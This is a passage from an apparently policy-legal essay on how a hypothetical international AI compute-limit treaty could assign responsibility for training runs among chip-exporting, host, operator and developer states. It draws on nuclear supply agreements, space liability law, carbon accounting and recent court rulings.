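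Al-Haq, a Palestinian human rights organisation, challenged the exception, relying partly on the Arms Trade Treaty and Article 16. In *The King (on the application of Al-Haq)*, the High Court judges Males and Steyn (2025) refused permission for the claim. They considered the question "a matter for the executive", according to the International Bar Association's *UK court rules supply of fighter jet parts to Israel is lawful*.

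Al-Haq then failed to get permission to appeal. The Court of Appeal's *The King on the application of Al-Haq* (2025) explains that two of Al-Haq's arguments failed because ministers had not claimed to be applying the export criteria when they made the exception.

The outcome therefore depended heavily on the division of powers between British courts and ministers, and it would not bind an international court. The facts are still a useful comparison, because Britain could not easily tell which spare parts would reach Israel, just as BIS cannot easily tell which customers will use a data center's chips. But an exporting state can require a data center to report on its customers for years after delivery, so it would have more difficulty justifying not knowing who uses the chips.

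The ICJ's July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change is closer to chip licensing in one respect, because it concerns ordinary private business. Some participants had argued that the rules on state responsibility were hard to apply because emitting greenhouse gases is not wrongful in itself and the emissions are difficult to attribute to particular states.

The International Court of Justice said that a state's failure to protect the climate could be wrongful, including when the state licenses fossil-fuel exploration, as the University of Eastern Finland's *The ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* explains. A state may also be responsible for failing to take the measures needed to limit emissions by private actors under its jurisdiction. HSF Kramer's *Defining State Obligations in a Warming World* says a state can be responsible without proof that its conduct caused particular damage,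 although causation matters for reparations.

This reasoning could apply to AI if states created a duty to limit training. Licensing the chips carelessly would then be wrongful for the United States, even if the French company's run was lawful for the company. Private parties carry out most AI training. Slaughter and May's *ICJ Advisory Opinion on States’ Climate-Related Obligations* notes that the Court also endorsed the view that due diligence is especially relevant to activities carried out mostly by private parties.

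But the Court was interpreting climate treaties and an established duty to prevent environmental harm, neither of which limits training runs. Völkerrechtsblog's *The Private Life of the ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* notes that the opinion does not address extraterritoriality. A state usually grants exploration licences for its own territory, but the French company trained in Abu Dhabi. BIS does make its licensing decisions in Washington, but the opinion doesn't settle whether that is enough.

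### The same training run under three sets of terms

Suppose the states in the imaginary treaty also agreed to take reasonable steps to keep exported chips out of runs above 10^24 operations. The United States' responsibility would then depend heavily on how it had handled the export.

BIS might license ten thousand H100s to an Emirati operator without conditions. The French company's training run would not be an American act, and Article 16 would not cover help to the company. But the United States would probably have broken its duty of care, because BIS could have worked out from the application that so many chips would pass the limit within days. The United States could more easily defend the sale of 100 H100s, which would need months to pass the limit.

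BIS might instead require the operator to report every planned run above 10^24 operations. This would not give the United States effective control, but BIS would learn of the French company's plans from the operator's report. BIS would then have to respond, for instance by telling the operator to refuse the customer, alerting the UAE or stopping further deliveries. If BIS responded and the company still trained the model, the United States would probably have met its duty, because it would have made a reasonable effort.

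If BIS received the report and did nothing, the United States would be in a worse position than if it had sold the chips without conditions, because it could not claim ignorance. If the operator hid the training run, a court would probably ask how carefully BIS had checked the operator's reports. Neglect of the kind BIS showed when it left end-use checks in China and Hong Kong undone would be strong evidence against the United States.

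Finally, Microsoft might operate the data center under US conditions. The United States could order Microsoft's parent company to stop the training run, but that power would not make the run an act of the United States. Even if US officials had urged Microsoft to accept the French company as a customer, they would only have encouraged it to rent out chips, not to break the limit.

The duty of care would probably be most demanding when Microsoft is the operator, because Microsoft is under US jurisdiction. The climate opinion's reasoning about private actors therefore fits this case better than the cases with an Emirati operator. But much of the duty would come from Microsoft's nationality, and a treaty could impose it even if Microsoft used Chinese chips.

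### The objection that conditions increase liability

An exporting government could object that these rules punish it for being careful. By attaching conditions, it learns more about how customers use its chips and gains more power to stop that use. If a court could hold that knowledge and power against it, the government might prefer to export the chips without conditions.

Conditions add little risk of attribution, because oversight does not amount to effective control. The objection is stronger under Article 16. If a host government is breaking the limit, an exporting state that reads the host's reports might be responsible for continuing to help, while one that never asked for reports might not. No duty of care currently applies to chip exports to offset the advantage of not asking, so a government that wants to minimise its legal risk has some reason to remain ignorant.

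Under a duty of care, a government could also be in breach for failing to ask how the chips would be used. Albania could not escape responsibility by denying that it knew about the mines, and a government that licensed ten thousand H100s could hardly claim to have had no reason to expect a large training run. Licence conditions could help the government show that it had acted responsibly. Germany's review of each arms licence seems to have helped it in 2024, and the Arms Trade Treaty requires exporting states to consider measures that reduce risk.

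This only partly answers the objection. Under the Srebrenica judgment, a state with more influence has to do more. A government that could inspect a data center and stop training there would have to use those powers, while one that had never negotiated them might claim that it had done all it could.

The duty would therefore have to cover the negotiations before delivery, when the exporting state has the most leverage because the buyer still wants the chips. A government that could have obtained reports and inspections at that stage should not be able to cite their absence as a defence later. One that obtained them and ignored the results would still face greater liability, but could avoid it by acting on what it learned.

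## How a compute limit could charge exported chips to the exporting state

States that adopted a compute limit could write their own rule on responsibility for private training runs into the treaty. Under Article 55 of the International Law Commission's articles, that special rule would take priority over the general ones. The treaty could, for example, count every training operation on a US-licensed chip against the United States, even if US officials neither controlled the training nor knew about it.

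Governments have already decided which states are responsible for nuclear material, satellites and greenhouse gases, all of which can involve several countries at once. The rule is different for each, and all three would need changes to work for chips.

### Nuclear suppliers keep rights over what they sell

When the United States sells a reactor or nuclear fuel, it keeps some control over what the buyer does with it. Its nuclear agreement with the UAE took effect on 17 December 2009, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The United Arab Emirates Nuclear Program and Proposed U.S. Nuclear Cooperation*. The *Agreement for Cooperation* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2009) requires the UAE to get US consent before sending the goods to another country or reprocessing the spent fuel, a way to extract plutonium. Both governments must keep accounts of the material and report their stocks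 on request.

If the UAE materially violated these terms, the United States could demand the goods back, but it would have to pay their fair market value. It would first have to consider whether the violation was deliberate and, if not, try to give the UAE time to correct it.

US rights also cover plutonium that the UAE produces with American goods. If the reactor is American, those rights cover all the plutonium made in it. If only the fuel is American, they cover a proportional share, so if 40% of the fuel is American, the US has a say over 40% of the plutonium. A treaty could divide a training run on chips from different countries in the same way, since computing operations can be divided as easily as kilograms. The finished model can't usefully be divided this way, because withholding 40% of its weights would serve no practical purpose.

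Several suppliers can have rights over the same uranium. GAO's *Nuclear Material* (2016) gives the example of uranium mined in Australia, converted in Canada, enriched in Europe and made into fuel in Japan, which could carry obligations to all four suppliers. Advanced chips also involve several countries, with American designs made in a Taiwanese factory using Dutch and Japanese machines. Nuclear suppliers can share rights over a batch of uranium because four states can each hold a right to give or refuse consent. But if four states each had to count the same training run against their compute allowances, they would count every operation four times.

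The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2003) replaced its requirement to report the foreign origin of uranium and similar material with a requirement to report the foreign obligations attached to it. A compute treaty could similarly attach an obligation to each chip when the exporting state approves its shipment, so nobody would have to decide whether the chip came from California or Taiwan.

Facilities can also exchange obligations on uranium without moving the uranium itself. GAO counted 817 such exchanges between US facilities from October 2003 to November 2015, made mostly to meet customers' requirements and avoid transport. Some facilities had exchanged more than they held, and GAO warned that this could put the United States in breach of its agreements. Exchanging obligations on paper would be a bad idea for chips, because an inspector needs to know which machines did the training.

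The biggest difference is that a nuclear supplier gains rights without taking on responsibility for misuse. If the UAE misused American uranium, no treaty would count that uranium against the United States. The supplier's rights have also been hard to use. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2011) found that US agencies had limited ability to account for American nuclear material overseas. The agencies replied that comprehensive tracking was unwarranted and impractical, according to the Arms Control Association, and the Energy Department pointed to inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog. No international body inspects AI chips, so an exporting state could not point to similar inspections.

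### Space law lets a victim choose among several states

The *Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects* (1972) makes every "launching state" liable. A state is a launching state if it launches a satellite, procures the launch, or provides the territory or facility for it. If France launches a Kenyan government satellite from Brazil, all three are launching states.

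If the satellite then falls on a house in Peru, Peru can claim full compensation from any of the three without proving fault. The state that pays can ask the others to contribute, and the three can agree on their shares in advance. *Outer Space Liability for Damages*, an encyclopedia article, notes that the earlier Outer Space Treaty also establishes liability without explicitly requiring fault or even a wrongful act. Charging under a compute limit would work in much the same way. A state would have to count a training run because of its link to the run, whether or not it had done anything wrong.

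The convention's list does not include the exporter of a part, however. If a German company had sold the satellite's engine, that sale alone would not make Germany a launching state. A compute limit that charged exported chips to the exporting state would therefore go further than space law does.

Space law also shows the problem with permanent liability. If a launching state's company sells a satellite in orbit, that state remains liable to victims, even if the buyer promises repayment. The buyer's state takes on no such liability if it had no part in the launch. Liameti, Brouma and Anagnostopoulou (2021), in *Transfer of Ownership In-Orbit*, argue that this "immutable link" creates unnecessary obstacles. Chips change hands far more easily than satellites, so a permanent charge on the original exporter would cause more trouble.

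What the states owe also differs. Under the space convention they owe compensation, and one state can pay it all and later recover part from the others. A compute limit applies to operations that have already taken place, and no payment can reverse them.

### Carbon accounts count the fire, not the mine

Coal is often mined in one country and burned in another. Willis (2024), in *Use of evidence and expertise in UK climate governance*, uses steel to show that the emissions could be counted at the mine that supplied the coal, the steelworks that burned it, or the building site that used the steel. Under UN guidelines, only the steelworks' emissions count towards a country's inventory, so a country that exports coal does not account for the emissions from burning it abroad.

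Counting at only one point in the chain prevents double counting, but Willis argues that it also lets governments ignore steps they could take elsewhere in the chain. The same criticism would apply to a compute limit that counted chips only against the host state. The United States could approve the export of a hundred thousand chips to Abu Dhabi without considering the training they would be used for.

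In *The Supply Chain of CO2 Emissions*, Davis, Peters and Caldeira (2011) calculated that internationally traded fuels accounted for 37% of global carbon dioxide emissions. They suggest that regulating these fuels at the well, mine or refinery might keep down administrative costs and leave fewer ways to escape the rules, because relatively few parties extract and refine fuel. The argument for charging chip exporters is similar.

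Emissions inventories already count some fuel by where people buy it. The GHG Management Institute explains that the IPCC's 1996 guidelines assign a vehicle's emissions to the country where it fills up. If a lorry fills up with diesel in Luxembourg and burns it in France, Luxembourg counts the emissions. The guidelines allow this on the expectation that the error will be small. Emissions from international flights and shipping are reported separately and left out of national totals. If the drafters of a compute limit leave a difficult category for later, it could also end up outside every country's total.

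A coal exporter could estimate the emissions from a shipment before it left port, because each tonne burns once and its emissions are fairly predictable. Liu, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Global Combustion CO2 Accounting Neglects the Origin of Traded Fossil Fuels*, used trade data to trace fuels back to the countries that extracted them. Allowing for differences between fuels of different origin changed the global emissions estimate by only 1%, although the change was over 4% for India. A chip exporter can't predict how much training a chip will do. An H100 running at half speed could do about 1.6 × 10^22 training operations in a year, or none if it were used all year to answer customers' questions.

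Economists also count emissions by consumption, assigning them to the country that uses the finished goods. Davis and Caldeira found that 22.5% of the emissions produced in China in 2004 went, on balance, into goods for consumers elsewhere, and suggested that sharing responsibility between producers and consumers could make a climate agreement easier. For AI, this would mean charging a model's training compute to the countries whose people use it. Nobody knows during training who those people will be, and a developer that publishes the weights may never find out, so consumption is a poor basis for a training limit.

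### One training run under four charging rules

Suppose a US developer trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, dividing the work between three countries:

- In the United States, an American company's data center does 1.5 × 10^26 operations on American chips.
- In the UAE, US-licensed chips do 1.0 × 10^26. An American cloud company runs the chips for 0.6 of this, and an Emirati company runs the chips for the other 0.4.
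- In Indonesia, a local company's data center does 0.5 × 10^26 on Chinese chips.

A run this large would take about 69,000 H100s working at half speed for 100 days. The treaty could charge it to the exporting state, the host state, the operator's home state or the developer's home state. The table gives the result for each option in units of 10^26 operations.

| Who counts the operations | United States | UAE | Indonesia | China |
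| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exporting state (licenses the chips) | 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Host state (has the data center) | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Operator's home state | 2.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Developer's home state | 3.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each row adds up to 3.0, so every operation counts exactly once. The exporting-state row includes the 1.5 on chips that never left the United States, because a supplier could otherwise avoid the count by keeping its chips at home.

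That row also depends on how the treaty defines an exporting state. If Chinese chips can leave China without a licence, the drafters will need another test, such as where the chip's designer is headquartered. The definition will also need to cover American chips that approved companies in the UAE now receive without a licence.

Suppose each state has a yearly allowance of 2 × 10^26 operations and does no other training that year. The United States breaks the limit if the treaty charges the exporter, the operator's home state or the developer's home state. If the treaty charges the host, the same training leaves the United States at 1.5 × 10^26 operations, and no state is in breach.

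Small changes can also alter the result. If the limit charges chips to their operator's home state, the US total is only 0.1 over the allowance, so the developer could avoid a breach by moving that much work from the American cloud company to the Emirati one. Under the same rule, if the Emirati company is G42 and it becomes American, the US total rises from 2.1 to 2.5. If the limit instead charges chips to the exporting state, replacing half the American chips in the UAE with Chinese ones would lower the US total to 2.0, which equals the allowance.

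Charging exported chips to the host state leaves the largest loophole for very large models. A developer could split a run of 3 × 10^27 operations equally among fifteen countries, and each country would stay within its allowance.

A cap of 2 × 10^26 on each training run closes that gap. The US developer's run exceeds the cap whichever state the treaty charges, so the charging rule decides only which states are responsible for it. The United States would be solely responsible if the treaty charged the developer's home state. It would share responsibility with China if the treaty charged exporters, and with the UAE and Indonesia if the treaty charged hosts or operators' home states.

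This works only if somebody recognises the three sites' work as one run, since each site is below the cap. The problem could get worse. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that progress in distributed training may let developers combine even small clusters for large runs.

Existing proposals mostly regulate individual training runs. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which set thresholds. The draft by Scher and colleagues bans training above 10^24 operations, another proposal bans it above 10^25, and two ban it above 10^27. The US developer's run would be illegal under the two stricter proposals, while the other two would require a licence or monitoring. The comparison lists no yearly allowance for a state, so under these proposals a rule charging exported chips to the exporting state would mainly decide which state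 is responsible for a run.

### Making several states answer together

The treaty could borrow from space law and make every state with any of the four links responsible for the training run, instead of choosing a single link. Those states would then agree among themselves how to divide the responsibility.

This has to work differently for each kind of limit. Under a yearly allowance, the shares must add up to the size of the run. The simplest method weights the four charging rules equally. In units of 10^26 operations, the United States would then count 2.275, the UAE 0.35, Indonesia 0.25 and China 0.125. The United States would still be over its allowance, but it would have less to gain from changing any one link. Moving the Emirati part to an American operator, for example, would add only 0.1 to the US total.

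Under a cap on each run, the states could be jointly responsible for the excess of 1.0 × 10^26 operations. The treaty body might require any one of them to cancel that much permitted training, and that state could then seek compensation from the others. When two states' satellites collide and harm a third state, the space convention makes the two states pay according to fault, or equally if nobody can establish fault. Under the same rule, the UAE would bear a larger share of the cost if the Emirati operator had hidden its part of the run.

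Joint responsibility gives every state a reason to watch the others, but it could be harsh on states with a small share. China supplied the chips for only a sixth of the training and might have to answer for all the excess. A government facing that risk could refuse to join, or forbid its companies to take part in international projects. Drafters could make a state with a share below, say, 20% responsible only for its own part.

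They would also need a reliable way to settle disputes. Under the space convention, a claims commission's decision is binding only if the states involved have agreed to be bound. That may be acceptable for compensation after an accident, but a state that had cancelled 1.0 × 10^26 operations of its own training would want to be more certain of recovering the other states' shares.

### The case for charging the exporter

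A rule that counted exported chips against the exporting state's limit would make very few governments responsible for training. Most advanced chips are Nvidia's, so the United States and China would probably be responsible for nearly all of it. A treaty body could check two exporters' accounts more easily than those of dozens of host states, some of which have little experience with data centers.

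BIS also has records of how many chips it has licensed, and TPP gives it a common measure of their speed. Two of the proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* would cap processing speed as well as training. The speed caps are 10^19 and 10^20 operations a second, roughly the combined peak speeds of 10,000 and 100,000 H100s. An exporting state could apply a speed cap when it approves an order, before anyone trains a model.

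The exporting state's records are much less useful for counting training. If the treaty charged the United States for all the computing that exported chips could do, the chips authorised for G42 in November 2025 would alone exceed its yearly allowance within 90 days. The treaty would have to charge for actual training instead, and the exporter can't determine how much training took place without information from operators and developers.

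The best argument for counting training abroad against the exporting state's compute limit is that it could change the terms of sale. The United States can now get the commercial and diplomatic benefits of chip exports without having to account for the training that follows. If that training counted against the US limit, BIS would have a strong reason to ask buyers how much training they planned and to require reports. It would also be asking at the time of sale, when buyers are most willing to cooperate.

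Counting exported chips against the exporting state's allowance would be politically difficult if every state had the same allowance. Richardson and colleagues cite an estimate that 54% of the world's computing capacity is in the United States. If American chips abroad were added, the US allowance would have to cover most of the world's training, and every run on those chips in Abu Dhabi or Paris would leave less of it for American developers. The US government would be tempted to stop exporting chips, or to keep the allowance for American companies and their partners.

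A larger US allowance would ease that pressure but let Washington decide who else could train. Importing states could instead transfer part of their allowances to the United States with each chip order. That would be fairer to American developers, but an importer such as the UAE would then give up allowance for training on its own territory, which is nearly the same as charging the host.

### Resale, older chips and other suppliers

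Resale is a difficulty. BIS might approve chips for an Emirati company in 2027, and a later buyer might train a banned model on them in another country in 2029. The best reply is that the charge, unlike a launching state's liability, need not be permanent. The owner would need US permission for many resales anyway, and the treaty could move the charge to the next host country when it registers the chips. The US nuclear agreement with the UAE has a similar step, since it covers goods only after the receiving government confirms that they will be subject to it.

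Smugglers do not register chips. Charging the exporter for missing chips would encourage it to look for them, but the charges could be absurdly large. Running at 40% utilization, the smuggled chips in Epoch AI's central estimate could perform ten times the example's yearly compute allowance in 90 days. Charging the state where inspectors find the chips, and requiring the exporter to investigate how they got there, would be more reasonable.

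It might be unfair to make the exporting state count training on chips it shipped before the treaty, because it set their export terms without knowing that it would have to count their use. Drafters could set a starting date, so that the exporter counts training on chips shipped after it and the host counts training on chips shipped earlier. The older chips would matter less each year as faster chips replaced them.

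States would still need an inventory of the older chips, and experience with nuclear material suggests this would take time. By June 2017, according to GAO's follow-up notes, the Energy Department had started to reconcile its records of US plutonium overseas and expected the work to take several years. For chips already in place, identifying the operator may be more useful than consulting export records, because the operator's home government can regulate it directly.

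Charging exporters would also leave out chips from suppliers outside the treaty. If China did not join, no member would count the 0.5 × 10^26 operations in Indonesia. The drafters could require the host to count training on any chip without a participating exporter. This would also give members some reason to prefer suppliers inside the treaty, because training on Chinese chips would count against the host's allowance while training on American chips would not.

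### Power over hosts and buyers

Counting training against the United States' limit seems unfair if it cannot stop that training. Once the chips are in an Emirati company's data center, BIS can threaten penalties but cannot switch them off. A treaty could give the exporter a right, like the one in the nuclear agreement, to buy back the chips after a serious violation. Chips are easier to move than reactors, but the host would still have to hand them over, and their return would not undo the training.

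Delivering the chips in batches is probably a better answer. If BIS released each batch only after satisfactory reports on the last one, the buyer would risk losing the remaining chips until its order was complete.

Host governments also have reason to object. If the United States had to count training in Abu Dhabi, it would want inspectors there, and the UAE would have less reason to do its own checks because the training would not use up its allowance. Many governments are trying to reduce foreign control over their data centers. For example, according to Tech Policy Press's *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying*, the European Union's Cloud and AI Development Act sets four tiers of requirements for European ownership and location, depending on how sensitive the infrastructure is.

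A host would accept inspections by joining the treaty, as states do in other areas. The UAE gave up uranium enrichment and reprocessing on its territory under its nuclear agreement, a much greater concession than letting inspectors count chips. But there are limits to what suppliers can ask. In 2011, GAO recommended that the State Department seek rights of access to check the security of US nuclear material abroad. The department said in 2015 that it had not done so because it did not believe partner countries would agree. Hosts accept IAEA inspectors, so they might accept international chip inspectors more readily than American officials.

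The last objection is that buyers could go elsewhere. Brookings (2026) already advises countries to diversify their AI suppliers and partners as part of what it calls "managed interdependence". That advice would become more attractive if American chips came with more inspections and were sold in smaller quantities. A buyer outside the treaty could turn to Chinese chips, and the agreement would lose its count of that buyer's chips and its influence over the buyer.

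The best reply is to include the main suppliers in the agreement, as the draft by Scher and colleagues would. If both the United States and China joined, a buyer would struggle to find comparable chips elsewhere. Counting exported chips against the exporter's limit without China in the agreement would penalise the United States for selling chips while leaving its main competitor free to sell replacements. The rule therefore makes sense only if China joins or Chinese companies remain unable to supply enough advanced chips for export.

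### Holding the exporter to its own duties

A more limited treaty could charge training to the host state and make the exporter answer only for what it does itself. It would set out four duties:

- Licensing. The exporting state approves large shipments only if the buyer promises to declare training runs above a set threshold and the host state has agreed to inspections.
- Reporting. It tells the treaty body about each shipment, and passes on declarations of training within a fixed time.
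- Inspection. It obtains rights of access before delivery and carries out a stated number of visits, jointly with the host or through an international inspectorate.
- Suspension of supply. It stops deliveries to an operator or host after a confirmed violation and resumes them only when somebody has corrected it.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, an arms control agreement, is an early example of such duties. Scher and colleagues cite it because it listed by name the ships that its members had to scrap. The treaty also restricted exports. A member could not build an outside country a warship that exceeded the treaty's limits on size and guns, and it had to tell the other members when it took on any warship order from an outside country. Ships built for these orders did not count towards the builder's own tonnage.

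Later practice supports the same approach. The UN General Assembly's *Application of the concept of the "launching State"* (2004) recommended that states consider national laws to authorise and continuously supervise private space activities. The American Society of International Law explains that, in the climate opinion, the wrongful act is the breach of a state's obligations, not the emission of greenhouse gases. An exporting state could likewise breach its duties even if a foreign company's training does not count as the state's own.

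In the three-country example, the United States would count 1.5 × 10^26 operations, the UAE 1.0 × 10^26 and Indonesia 0.5 × 10^26. If the Emirati company declares its 0.4 × 10^26 operations to BIS and BIS passes the declaration on in time, the United States has met its reporting duty, even if the treaty body later finds that the whole run was over the cap. If BIS withholds the declaration, the United States is in breach, but the 0.4 × 10^26 operations still count against the UAE.

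This version deals with several of the objections. The United States would not have to answer for training runs on Chinese hardware or on chips resold without its knowledge. The host would still have the main responsibility for its territory and a reason to supervise it. If a buyer hid a run despite proper inspections, the exporter would have met its obligation but would then have to suspend supply.

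The duties must be specific enough for other states to check. A requirement to visit every site with more than 10,000 H100s once a year would avoid the years of argument that "adequate supervision" would invite. The exporter must also be able to carry out the duties. *Fed Agencies Fail To Visit 11 Foreign Sites Hosting U.S. Nuclear Material* (Bradley and Tabirian, 2015) reported a GAO finding that US teams had not made a security visit in over 20 years to any of 11 foreign sites that held more than 3,500 kilograms of highly enriched American uranium. The Energy Department blamed technical concerns and political challenges, including access. If the United States could neglect bomb-grade uranium for that long, a promise to inspect data centers would need a budget and a deadline.

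An exporting state might also carry out every duty while selling far more chips than its customers could lawfully use for training. It could argue, often correctly, that most of the chips would run finished models. The suspension duty would partly solve this problem if it applied to host states as well as companies. For instance, once the UAE had used up its allowance, the United States would have to withhold further chips until the next year or until the UAE showed that they were for inference. If the United States delivered them anyway, it would be responsible for that decision.
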